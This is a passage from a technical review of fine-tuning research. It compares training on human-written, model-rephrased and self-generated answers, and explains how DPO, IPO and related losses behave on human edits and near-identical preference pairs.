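Fine-tuning a model on one task often makes it worse at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) measured how much this forgetting depends on who wrote the training answers. They fine-tuned two instruction-following models, Meta's Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 2 2B, on programming or competition mathematics. Both tasks come with human-written solutions, which the researchers also had each model rephrase in its own style. For another dataset, the model answered every question many times (32, for example), and the researchers kept only the answers that agreed with the human solution.

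The human programming solutions had an average perplexity of 4.83 under Llama, compared with 1.69 for Llama's rephrasings and 1.16 for its own answers. Each table cell gives the change on the task the model was trained on, then the average change on other tasks, both as a percentage of the score before fine-tuning.

| Training answers | Llama, programming | Llama, mathematics | Gemma, programming | Gemma, mathematics |
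| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human solutions | −2.2 / −34.7 | −17.8 / −14.1 | −21.8 / −38.2 | −22.8 / −36.7 |
| The model's rephrasings | −9.6 / −5.3 | +4.8 / −1.1 | −4.7 / −3.2 | −28.8 / −14.1 |
| The model's own correct answers | +1.6 / +3.1 | +9.6 / +0.3 | +5.7 / −8.1 | +9.1 / −1.7 |
| Human solutions, surprising tokens masked | +3.2 / −0.2 | +6.4 / −0.3 | 0.0 / +0.4 | +7.8 / −2.9 |

Training on the model's own answers worked far better than training on the human solutions in every column. Rephrasing protected the model's other abilities but taught the task poorly, since three of the four runs left the model worse at it. Wu and colleagues had removed rephrasings with a wrong final answer but had not checked the reasoning leading up to the answer.

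For the last row, they kept the human solutions but left every token with a perplexity above 2.5 (a model probability below 40%) out of the loss. This excluded roughly a fifth to a quarter of the tokens. The masked human text did about as well as the model's own answers, even though the model still had the full human text as context. This suggests that most of the forgetting came from training the model to produce words it found improbable, and less from the unfamiliar context that causes exposure bias.

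However, masking would be a bad way to handle corrections. If the model gives "China" a probability of 0.3 in the Everest answer, the mask removes the one word the annotator supplied.

Part of the gap between human and model text also comes from the training settings. Human solutions made both models worse at the task they were meant to teach, which suggests that the training was too aggressive. When Wu and colleagues cut Llama's learning rate (the size of each training step) by a factor of 200, the human solutions improved its programming by 1.3% and lowered its performance elsewhere by only 1.6%. With Gemma, masking a random quarter of the tokens cut forgetting from 38.2% to 8.6%, although the model still lost 15.6% on the task itself. The paper also gives three figures, from −15.5% to −25.2%, for what seems to be the same unmasked Gemma run, so small differences in its tables mean little.

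### Choosing answers that the model finds probable

A developer can also stay close to a model's own output by choosing among existing answers. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, gathered several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest probability under the model being trained. They trained base models on prompts from two public datasets. The table gives the average score over six measures of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

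| Answers used | Training examples | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least probable for each prompt | 350,400 | 30.8 | 25.5 | 42.6 |
| Random | 350,400 | 32.8 | 28.1 | 46.1 |
| Most probable for each prompt | 350,400 | 35.9 | 31.9 | 48.6 |
| All answers to the same prompts | 1.03 million | 34.2 | 29.9 | 44.8 |

(The paper labels the first row "Highest", but its description of the comparison and the poor scores both point to the least probable answers.)

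The prompts are the same in every row, so the differences come from the answers. Training on the most probable answers beat training on random ones by 2.5 to 3.8 points, and also beat training on three times as much data. Familiarity alone may not explain the gain. The paper defines an answer's probability as the product of its token probabilities, which falls with every extra token. Unless the selection method adjusted for length, it favours short answers, which may differ in quality as well as familiarity.

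Zhang and colleagues also drew ten answers per prompt from a single strong model, Qwen2.5 72B, which narrows the differences in quality. Training Mistral on the most probable of the ten gave a win rate of 28.1% on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to compare answers and corrects the score for length. Training on an existing dataset of answers from the same model gave 25.8%.

Training on a model's own answers, the extreme case of data close to its output, made the results worse. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on solutions to reasoning problems, had it write new solutions, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on those. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 29.4, compared with 36.8 when trained on the original solutions, and Mistral and a smaller Llama lost 4 to 5 points. The researchers attribute the drop to a loss of variety. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model may also write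 worse solutions than the larger models that supplied the original data.

### The model's own text goes stale

A model's rollouts stop being on-policy as fine-tuning changes it. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) examined how much this matters by comparing SFT with reinforcement learning, which draws new samples at every step. In the SFT runs, Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters trained on correct answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model. Each table cell gives the gain on the trained task, then the average change on other tasks, including safety tests, both in percentage points.

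| | Instruction following | General knowledge | Arithmetic puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT on the larger model's answers | +25.2 / −27.8 | +11.1 / −38.5 | +25.5 / −36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | +18.4 / −3.4 | +14.6 / +0.2 | +60.4 / +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SFT on the larger model's answers | +24.2 / −5.6 | +9.4 / −14.6 | +10.4 / −29.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reinforcement learning | +17.0 / −0.2 | +8.4 / −0.2 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

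Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in more ways than where its text comes from, so the researchers removed the other differences one at a time. Dropping the penalty for moving away from the starting model changed little in most runs. A simpler algorithm without the usual comparison between samples taught the model less but caused about as little forgetting.

They then kept SFT and changed only the training text. When a model trained on its own correct answers, sampled once before training began, it still forgot much more than it did under reinforcement learning for a similar gain. When two Qwen models trained on answers that the researchers resampled before each pass through the prompts, they matched or beat the target accuracy of SFT on the larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. A dataset of annotated answers resembles the first setup, because someone samples the text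 once and the model then trains on that fixed set.

Chen and colleagues explain the difference through two versions of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

SFT minimises Σ target(y) · log( target(y) / model(y) )

Reinforcement learning minimises Σ model(y) · log( model(y) / target(y) )

Here y ranges over all possible answers, and "target" is the distribution that training aims for. SFT weights each answer by how common it is in the target. If the model almost never gives an answer that is common in the target, that answer's term is large, and training shifts probability to it, partly at the expense of things the model already does well. Reinforcement learning weights each answer by how often the model gives it, so training mostly adjusts what the model already writes.

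In a toy example that illustrates this, the model has one bell curve for its old abilities and another for the new task. By the time the SFT version had mostly learned the new task, its overlap with the old abilities had fallen by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the reinforcement learning version kept the old curve nearly intact. With a single curve for everything, the result reverses, and SFT forgets slightly less (0.64 against 0.70). The explanation therefore assumes that a language model keeps its abilities fairly separate, which is plausible, though the toy example cannot show it.

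*On-Policy Distillation* (Thinking Machines Lab, October 2025) reports a simpler test. The lab's researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own answers, without selecting among them. The model had nothing to learn from this text, yet its score on an instruction-following test fell at every practical learning rate. The researchers suggest that any finite batch of samples differs slightly from the model's true distribution. Training on the batch therefore changes the model a little, and the remaining samples no longer quite match its distribution.

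Wu and colleagues, by contrast, saw little forgetting after training on samples drawn once. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of add-on weights, and sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which gives more predictable text. Either choice could explain why they saw less forgetting.

Fresh samples need new human annotation. Token-level correction took 516 seconds per prompt in the onPanda trial, and at that rate annotating 10,000 prompts again would take about 1,430 hours per round. Using a small dataset and a low learning rate limits the drift with less work, but the model also learns less.

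### Using a human answer as an example

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, propose a way to learn from a human answer without copying its words. Their method belongs to on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes an answer and a teacher model scores each token. Here the teacher is the same model, except that it has the human answer in its prompt as an example. In its basic form, the score for a token is

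r = log P_teacher(token) − log P_student(token)

Suppose the student writes "Nepal and India" and gave "India" a probability of 0.6. The teacher, which has the correct answer in front of it, gives "India" a probability of 0.01. The score is log(0.01/0.6), or about −4.1, and training makes "India" less probable at that point. The student never has to reproduce the human sentence. (In practice, Shenfeld and colleagues had the best results when they compared the two models' full lists of token probabilities with a different loss.)

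They tested this mainly on Qwen2.5 7B. After training on questions and answers about natural disasters that happened in 2025, the model answered 89% of new questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after SFT. On questions that needed the facts only indirectly, such as which countries required humanitarian aid, it scored 98%, compared with 80% after SFT. On science questions, tool use and medical reasoning, it learned more than with SFT and lost little performance on other tasks.

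The contrast was larger for Olmo 3 7B Think, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The researchers trained it on medical questions whose example answers contained no reasoning. SFT lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its answers by almost a third. Self-distillation raised accuracy to 43.7% and kept its answers nearly as long as before.

In a comparison directly relevant to edited text, they had the teacher write complete answers in advance and trained the student on them. These answers were in the student's own style but came from someone else's example. This beat SFT on the original answers but was consistently worse than scoring the student's own answers. Familiar wording therefore helped, and training on the student's current output helped further.

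The method did worse than SFT on a 3-billion-parameter model, which was too weak to learn much from an example in its prompt, but 4 points better at 7 billion and 7 points better at 14 billion. Training took about four times as long. The method also had trouble with large changes in behaviour, such as teaching a model to reason aloud when it didn't before. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, a conference paper on distillation in general, adds that the student and teacher need compatible ways of thinking and that the teacher must have abilities the student lacks.

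If these results hold for people's edits, the wording of an edited answer would matter less, because the model would use the answer as an example and write its own version. Post-editing would then lose its main disadvantage as training data, though it would still take longer. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes a related method that gives the teacher feedback such as error messages, so a short note from an annotator might also work instead of an edited answer.

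### On-policy pairs for DPO

The argument for on-policy preference pairs starts from the DPO loss:

L = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y₁)/π₀(y₁) ) − log( π(y₂)/π₀(y₂) ) ] )

Here y₁ is the preferred answer, y₂ the rejected one, π the model in training, π₀ its starting state, σ the logistic function and β a hyperparameter. Only the two answers in the pair appear in the formula, so a pair the model would never write has little effect on the answers it does write. With on-policy pairs, the rejected answer is a mistake the model makes.

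By 2024 many researchers favoured on-policy pairs for this kind of reason. Tajwar and colleagues recommended them in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. Tang and colleagues argued the same year that online training, which keeps sampling from the model, has the advantage because it improves what the model generates, whereas offline training mainly improves how well the model tells good answers from bad. Meta used similar reasoning when it trained Llama 3 with several rounds of DPO. It mainly used the latest batches of human preferences, collected with the best models from earlier rounds, so that the answers stayed close to those of the model in training. Meta's choice is not evidence of how much this helped.

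Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, found that on-policy data is not the best choice for some models. They trained five models with DPO in two rounds. In each round they used either static pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers from many models, or on-policy pairs generated by the model itself. One reward model labelled all the pairs, so the labels followed the same standard. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

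| Model | Before | Static | On-policy | Static, then static | Static, then on-policy | On-policy, then static | On-policy, then on-policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 27.8 | 40.6 | 36.4 | 44.5 |
| Zephyr 7B | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 19.2 |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.8 |
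| Pythia 6.9B | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

Llama, the strongest model at the start, always gained more from its own answers than from static pairs. The three weakest models did better with static pairs at every step. Zephyr did best with static pairs in the first round and with its own answers in the second.

Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. A weak model seldom produces a good answer, so pairs of its own answers contain little information about what people prefer, and it needs varied examples from elsewhere. After training on those, it produces good answers often enough for its own pairs to be useful, and the quality of the answers then matters more than their variety.

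To separate these properties from the origin of the text, they trained Zephyr on answers written by Llama 3, which were better than those in UltraFeedback but less varied. Although these answers were off-policy for Zephyr, their effect was similar to that of on-policy pairs. In the first round, Llama's answers raised the win rate by 5.4 points, compared with 5.6 for Zephyr's own answers and 12.7 for the static pairs. After a round of static pairs, Llama's answers added 8.6 points, compared with 12.5 for Zephyr's own answers and 3.0 for more static pairs. Zephyr's own answers therefore led Llama's by four points, but without the adjustment for length both reached a win rate of about 37%. Much of the apparent advantage of on-policy data may therefore come from the quality of the answers.

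The researchers use this account to design a test that a developer can run before training. For each prompt, a preference model compares the model's two answers with the two static ones, in four comparisons. If the model's own answers win more than half overall, the developer should use on-policy pairs. (The paper's formula for the score reverses the two sides, but only this reading fits its algorithm and results.) At the start, Llama's own answers won 62% of the comparisons, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. After a round of training on static pairs, Zephyr's won 66%.

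The test failed for one of these three models. After a round of on-policy pairs, Zephyr's answers won 58% of comparisons, yet static pairs still helped it more. When Sun and colleagues adjusted the comparison for length, Zephyr's answers won only 46%. The pattern was similar with another preference method, SLiC-HF, so the account is not specific to DPO. In one SLiC-HF run, however, Llama's win rate fell from 28.9% to 12.7% when on-policy pairs followed static ones.

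Ranking a weak model's rollouts is a poor use of annotators' time because the answers differ little in quality. An editor can still add a good answer to the pair.

### Adjusting the loss to suit static pairs

In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) argue that offline data can match on-policy data if the training method changes. With standard losses, on-policy data gave Llama 3 8B win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as offline data did. With a modified loss, the same offline data closed the gap.

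The researchers made two changes. After each step, they reset the reference model, π₀ in the DPO formula, to the previous version of the model in training. They also capped how much any single token's ratio π/π₀ could affect the loss, with different limits for increases and decreases. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, the modified method worked when they sampled training data up to 64 times less often.

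The idea comes from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge gambles. People tend to overrate the chance of extreme outcomes, so a 20% chance of winning $100 may feel like 30%. Liu and colleagues argue that good training data should reflect what people think a model is likely to write. They argue that on-policy samples come fairly close to this, and that the caps move any data closer. They assume, but did not measure, that people misjudge the probabilities of text as they do those of gambles. The training results would stand even if this assumption were wrong.

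Liu and colleagues found some offline data that worked as well as on-policy data in each setting, but they do not claim that all offline data will. Their result and the masking experiment by Wu and colleagues suggest that a developer can reduce the harm from unfamiliar text by changing how the model trains on it, without paying for new text.

### How far this applies to edited answers

The human text in these experiments was mostly much further from the model's own writing than an edited answer is. The human programming solutions had a perplexity of 4.83 to Llama, whereas post-edited answers in the onPanda trial had 1.60 and token-corrected answers 1.18. These figures are only roughly comparable because the models and texts differ. In the programming data, Llama's rephrasings were closest to post-edited answers, with a perplexity of 1.69. Training on them lowered Llama's performance on other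 tasks by 5.3%, compared with 34.7% for the human solutions. Training on post-edited answers therefore probably causes a much smaller loss than in the headline results.

The comparisons also change both the origin and the quality of the answers. Wu and colleagues kept the model's own answers only if they were correct, which is possible only for questions the model can already answer some of the time. Annotators are most useful on the remaining questions, where the model has no good answer of its own to train on, so an experiment that omits those questions favours the model's own text.

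Zhang and colleagues held the prompts constant but let the quality of the answers vary, and Sun and colleagues showed how much quality can matter. The on-policy distillation results come closest to holding content fixed, since the teacher's text comes from the same demonstrations as the SFT text. But those demonstrations were reference answers, not edited drafts from the model.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect

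A clean test would change the wording of each answer but not its content. One group of annotators would post-edit one rollout for each of 1,000 prompts, and another group would make token-level corrections to the same rollouts. The model would then train separately on four versions of the answers.

| Training text | What it is for |
| --- | --- |
| Post-edited answers | The baseline |
| The same answers, reworded by the model and checked by a person | Same content, in the model's own wording |
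| Post-edited answers, with restyled words left out of the loss but corrections kept | Separates improbable targets from unfamiliar context |
| Token-corrected answers | The method whose advantage is in question |

If the reworded answers train a better model than the post-edited ones, closeness to the model's output helps in itself. If the two do equally well and token-corrected answers still train a better model, the advantage of the token-corrected answers lies in their content, perhaps because annotators notice different errors. Someone would have to check every rewording, because rephrasing introduced mistakes in the experiments by Wu and colleagues. Raters who don't know the source of each answer should also grade all four versions before training, so that a difference in quality isn't mistaken for a difference in wording.

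Each version needs its own learning-rate search. Human solutions looked very harmful at one rate and nearly harmless at another, and a shared rate would probably favour whichever text is easiest for the model. The researchers should measure errors in answers to new prompts, performance on unrelated tasks, and the perplexity of the training text after each pass, which would show how quickly the text goes stale. For preference training, they could use the original rollout as the rejected answer in every pair and change only the preferred one.

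The test is affordable. At the times measured in the onPanda trial, post-editing and correcting 1,000 rollouts would take about 340 hours, or about $5,100 at $15 an hour. The evaluation would also take a fair amount of work, because raters would have to make nearly 800 comparisons for each pair of models to give an 80% chance of detecting that one wins 55% of direct comparisons instead of 50%.

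## What happens when human edits are turned into preference pairs?

When an annotator edits an answer, the original and the edited version form a preference pair. Training on the pair also shows the model the wording the editor rejected, which the edited text alone does not contain. But the two texts are often nearly identical, which makes them hard to use with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Preference training on edits has worked best after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or with a loss that suits the data. On its own, it worked for English–German translation but did little for English–Russian, English–Hindi and English–Turkish.

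### An edit as a preference

Berger and colleagues point out that two careful people can rank a pair of translations differently when one reads better and the other is more faithful. An editor doesn't face that choice, because they write the second text to match a preference they already have. Berger and colleagues therefore describe edits as reliable preferences by construction. Translation companies usually publish the edited text and discard the machine's version, which loses the record of what the editor objected to.

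A preference pair made from a human edit ranks the whole edited text above the original, so needless restyling counts as an improvement along with the real correction. The same can happen in pairs from token-level correction. Any error the editor misses stays in both texts.

Edits can also come from users, who correct a draft because they need the result. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) treats each edit as a preference, an example for SFT, and a cost that grows with the amount of editing. Answers that nobody changed can't form a preference pair, but they can still be used as examples with a cost of zero. Some of them may have gone unchanged only because the user read them carelessly.

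According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's annotators compared two answers from different models and rated on a four-step scale how much better the preferred one was. Meta then encouraged them to improve the preferred answer by editing it directly or telling the model what to fix. Part of the data therefore has three ranked answers (edited, preferred, rejected), which can form three pairs. For DPO, Meta used only the pairs with a clear preference and discarded those with similar answers. It didn't publish a comparison with and without the edited answers, so their effect on the models is unknown.

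### What DPO does with two nearly identical texts

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the DPO loss from a simple model of choice. Each answer has a hidden reward r, and a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)). The language model should earn a high reward but pays a penalty for moving away from its starting state π₀. The best model under those terms is

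π(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where β sets the size of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for r gives β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Subtracting one reward from the other removes that term and gives the DPO loss from the previous section. With S(y) as shorthand for log( π(y)/π₀(y) ), it reads

L = −log σ( β · [ S(y₁) − S(y₂) ] )

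S(y) measures how much more probable an answer has become since training began. An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so S(y) is a sum with one term for each token w:

S(y) = Σₜ log( π(wₜ | x, w₁ … wₜ₋₁) / π₀(wₜ | x, w₁ … wₜ₋₁) )

Here x is the prompt. Suppose an editor changes "Nepal and India. Hillary…" to "Nepal and China. Hillary…" in the Everest answer. The table gives invented probabilities before and partway through training, and ignores punctuation.

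| Word | In the edited text | In the original text | Added to S(y₁) − S(y₂) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nepal | 0.80 → 0.50 | 0.80 → 0.50 | 0 |
| and | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0 |
| China / India | 0.30 → 0.45 | 0.60 → 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Hillary | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.50 → 0.40 | 0.22 |

"Nepal" and "and" follow the same text in both answers, so their probabilities are the same in both and their terms cancel. The loss doesn't change when "Nepal" drops from 0.80 to 0.50, which can happen as a side effect because the same weights produce every probability. "Hillary" also appears in both answers, but it comes after "China" in one and "India" in the other, so its terms don't cancel. Training lowered the loss partly by making "Hillary" less probable after "India", although nobody objected to that word.

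With a β of 0.1, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.65, but the probability of the edited text has also fallen, from 10.8% to 10.1%.

In preference pairs from token-level correction, the text before the correction cancels out of the DPO loss, but everything after it counts, including any change of style in the regenerated part. In pairs from post-editing, an early edit leaves almost nothing to cancel. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) describes a DPO loss that avoids this by comparing only the editor's replacement with the words it replaced, given the same preceding text. The correction record that onPanda exports contains the data required to compute this loss. The paper trains with an ordinary SFT-style loss on the edits and leaves a systematic comparison with DPO to future work.

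Meta also had trouble with tokens shared by both answers in a pair. When the DPO loss included the special tokens that mark an answer's header and end, Meta's models could repeat the end of an answer or stop abruptly. Meta suspected that the loss was pushing the probability of the same token up and down at once, and excluded those tokens from the loss.

### Training on the changed words

*Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023) treats each word according to what the editor did with it, rather than comparing whole texts. The data came from Abridge, whose software drafts medical notes from doctor-patient conversations. Doctors and scribes corrected the drafts as part of their normal work, without special instructions, and changed about 6% of the tokens.

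Their method, SALT, aligns the draft with the edited version. In one of their examples, the draft is "patient takes one aspirin daily" and the edited note is "patient doesn't want to take aspirin". The alignment identifies "takes", "one" and "daily" as words that the editor removed. For a removed word to which the model gives probability p, the loss is

−log(1 − p)

and for words that the editor kept or added it is the usual −log p. If the model gives "takes" a probability of 0.8, the penalty is 1.61, and at 0.1 it is only 0.11. The kept words "patient" and "aspirin" become more probable in both texts, whereas DPO would push against "aspirin" in the draft.

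Yao and colleagues compared the methods on the small GPT-2 model, measuring how many words a new summary shared with the edited one on a scale from 0 to 1. SFT on the edited notes scored 0.381, DPO scored 0.379 or 0.372 depending on β, and SALT scored 0.394. They attribute DPO's lower scores to the fact that it penalises the entire draft, although most of the draft's words also appear in the edited note. The differences are small, but the explanation has some support from later work, since DPO had similar trouble with nearly identical answers in the 2025 study of marked text spans.

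SALT also reduced forgetting in a different model, T5. SFT on the edits lowered the same word-overlap score on the company's older notes from 36.1 to 34.3 (out of 100), while SALT lowered it to 34.8. Mixing in some of the older data, with the human-written notes treated as edits of the model's drafts, raised the score to 36.3 and also gave the best score on the edited notes. Human raters checked only 25 examples, all from the older data, so the evidence is mainly word overlap with the editors' text, which favours any method that imitates the editors.

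### When the preferred text becomes less probable

In the Everest example, the preferred text lost probability while the loss improved. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this effect likelihood displacement and investigated where the lost probability goes. They prompted models to say in one word whether they agreed with a statement. After brief SFT on the preferred words, they ran DPO on one prompt with one pair of words. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

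| Model | Preferred word | Rejected word | Probability of the preferred word | Opposite words that gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

A model trained with DPO to prefer "No" to "Never" ended up saying "Yes" because of how models score words. A model represents each word as a vector (a list of numbers) and scores the word by multiplying that vector by a vector for the text so far. DPO moves the text's vector in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's vector.

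Suppose each vector has two numbers, one for agreement and one for emphasis, with "No" at (−2, 0), "Never" at (−3, 1) and "Yes" at (2, 0). "No" minus "Never" is (1, −1). A step in that direction changes the score of "Never" by −4, of "No" by −2 and of "Yes" by +2. "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains on both, because "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning and the subtraction removes it.

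The effect also appeared in a realistic task, when Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. The training pairs came from the models' own answers, and for more than 70% of the prompts both answers were already refusals. Training lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. They note that DPO often improves models in practice, so displacement must often be harmless, moving probability to answers that are just as good.

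To predict which pairs cause it, they add up the model's internal vectors over all positions of the preferred answer (call the sum a) and of the rejected answer (b), and compute

CHES = a·b − a·a

Training on pairs with higher scores caused more displacement, while training on the lowest-scoring pairs made the preferred answers more probable. Two identical texts score 0, which is the maximum if a and b are equally large, so a light edit that keeps the answer's length should score close to 0. The number of words by which two answers differed didn't predict displacement in the same experiments, but these used general preference datasets. In one of them, UltraFeedback, different language models wrote the answers (*DPO-Shift*, 2025), so few of its pairs would resemble an edit and its original.

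Displacement was still an active research problem in 2026. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on it and looks for losses that resist it. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows that in a 410-million-parameter model, the probabilities of both answers fall while the gap between them widens. The usual protection is an added SFT term that keeps the preferred answer probable, which Meta used for Llama 3 with a weight of 0.2. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that such a term largely prevented the fall, but it didn't test the same training without the term. In the refusal experiment, an SFT term prevented the drop in refusals, but keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusals more.

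### Five ways to train on translators' edits

Berger and colleagues tested edited pairs directly, using data from public competitions in automatic post-editing. The data included 7,000 English–German translations from Wikipedia and 9,290 English–Russian translations from Microsoft's software localisation. Each example had a source sentence, a machine translation and a human edit. Translators left only 6% of the German translations unchanged, compared with more than half of the Russian ones.

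The model was Tower-Base, a multilingual model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. For preference training, Berger and colleagues used identity preference optimisation (IPO) instead of DPO. DPO always rewards a wider gap between the two texts, although its push weakens as the gap grows. IPO aims for a fixed gap:

L = ( S(y₁) − S(y₂) − 1/(2β) )²

They chose IPO because the edit is always preferred to the original, and a loss with no stopping point could keep pushing the probabilities of the same pair apart. They trained with SFT alone, IPO alone, the sum of the two losses, SFT followed by IPO, and SFT followed by the combined loss. The table gives scores from XCOMET-XXL, a model that rates translations (higher is better), and how much higher the trained model's log-probability was for the edits than for the machine translations, in nats per token.

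| | German score | Russian score | German gap | Russian gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine translations in the data | 94.47 | 91.35 | – | – |
| Human edits in the data | 97.01 | 93.78 | – | – |
| Tower-Base, untrained | 94.75 | 65.07 | 0.049 | 0.161 |
| SFT | 97.01 | 93.55 | 0.073 | 0.133 |
| IPO | 97.18 | 72.90 | 0.134 | 0.217 |
| SFT and IPO losses combined | 97.51 | 93.73 | 0.124 | 0.240 |
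| SFT, then IPO | 97.48 | 94.40 | 0.157 | 0.263 |
| SFT, then combined loss | 97.57 | 94.76 | 0.150 | 0.419 |

SFT followed by training with the combined loss scored highest for both languages, and for Russian it significantly beat every other method. It also scored above the human edits, but this may be due as much to how XCOMET scores translations as to their quality.

IPO alone failed for Russian because Tower-Base could hardly do the task. It often translated its instructions into Russian and ignored the source sentence. The model gave both the edit and the machine translation a low probability to begin with, and widening the gap between them didn't teach it to produce either one. IPO also can't learn from pairs where the edit and the original are identical, because their terms cancel and the loss never changes. That left about 4,000 usable Russian pairs, while SFT could use all 9,290.

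A weakness of SFT was that it also made the machine translations more probable. The model never trained on them, but their probability rose because they share most of their words with the edits. On the Russian data, the machine translations gained more than the edits did, and the gap narrowed from 0.161 to 0.133. After IPO alone, both became less probable. Berger and colleagues suggest that lowering the probability of the machine translation also lowers that of the edit, or that widening the gap requires the model to move probability to other texts. Either would be likelihood displacement, here in pairs where one text is an edit of the other.

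A fixed gap also requires large probability changes when a pair differs by only one word. Berger and colleagues set β to 0.1, so as the formula is written, the gap has to reach 5. If "China" starts with a probability of 0.3 and "India" with 0.6, and nothing after them changes, training has to bring "China" to about 0.99 and "India" to about 0.01. In a pair with many differences, each changed word contributes a small part of the gap. Berger and colleagues say the fixed gap is a likely flaw and suggest varying it with the similarity of the texts.

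The gains over SFT are modest, at about half a point for German and 1.2 points for Russian. They were measured with automatic metrics and no human judges, and a smaller version of XCOMET was also used to decide when to stop training. MetricX, a different metric, also ranked SFT followed by preference training above SFT alone. Even the best German model assigned the machine translation a higher probability than the edit in about 30% of test pairs.

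The machine translations in this data came from other systems, and untrained Tower-Base already scored slightly above them in German. When the model in training outperforms the corrected system by a wider margin, even the translators' edits can be worse than the model's own translations.

### Edits of a system that is no longer in use

Amazon's translation service handles millions of text segments a month and periodically replaces its translation system with a stronger one. It still has translators' edits of the old system's output, but collecting new edits for every new model would cost too much. Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) call these old edits stale preferences in *StalePO*. They consider the edits worse overall than the new model's output but still better in a few respects, such as following the company's style guide.

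Dhaipule and colleagues found evidence that human edits keep the old system's wording. Across 24,220 English–Hindi segments, they measured the share of words that would have to change to turn one text into another. The average was 0.426 from the old system's translation to the human edit and 0.517 from the new model's translation to the same edit. The edit was closer to the old system's translation in 55.3% of segments and closer to the new model's in 23.7%. This shows that the editors' starting text shaped their wording, but not that the edits are worse. The researchers didn't publish quality scores for the edits.

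The new model was GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI with 120 billion parameters. For Hindi, the researchers used a classifier to keep about 24,000 edits that made formal language more conversational or corrected punctuation. For Turkish, they used 10,000 unfiltered edits. In each pair, the human edit was the preferred text and the old system's translation was the rejected one.

StalePO changes the DPO loss so that the model learns from the difference between the two texts without imitating either. The preference part pushes both texts down, and the rejected one further:

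L_pref = σ(R(y₁)) − σ(R(y₁) − R(y₂))

R is the DPO reward plus an extra term, defined in the formula after next. Suppose R(y₁) is 1 and R(y₂) is −1. The DPO loss would be 0.13, and it would be the same if the values were −1 and −3, because it depends only on the difference between them. L_pref is −0.15 in the first case and −0.61 in the second, so the model lowers its loss by making both texts less probable.

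Pushing texts down doesn't determine what the model writes instead, so an anchor protects its own translation y₀, which the researchers sampled before training:

L_anchor = max( 0, log( π₀(y₀)/π(y₀) ) )

The anchor penalty is zero as long as y₀ is at least as probable as it was at the start. If the probability of y₀ halves, the penalty is 0.69.

The last component limits how far the model's predictions shift at each position:

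R(y) = β · [ S(y) + α · Σₜ KL( π₀(· | x, w₁ … wₜ₋₁) ‖ π(· | x, w₁ … wₜ₋₁) ) ]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the starting and current models' probabilities for every possible next token. S(y) depends only on the tokens in the text, so a model could satisfy the other two parts while concentrating its probability on a few words at each step. The sum over positions makes the loss sensitive to such shifts. The full loss is L_pref + λ · L_anchor, with λ = 1 and α = 0.25 in the main runs.

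Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 5,000 test segments on seven criteria, including style, fluency, accuracy and terminology. The main measure was the share of segments that passed all seven. The table shows the percentage-point change from the untrained GPT-OSS for English–Hindi.

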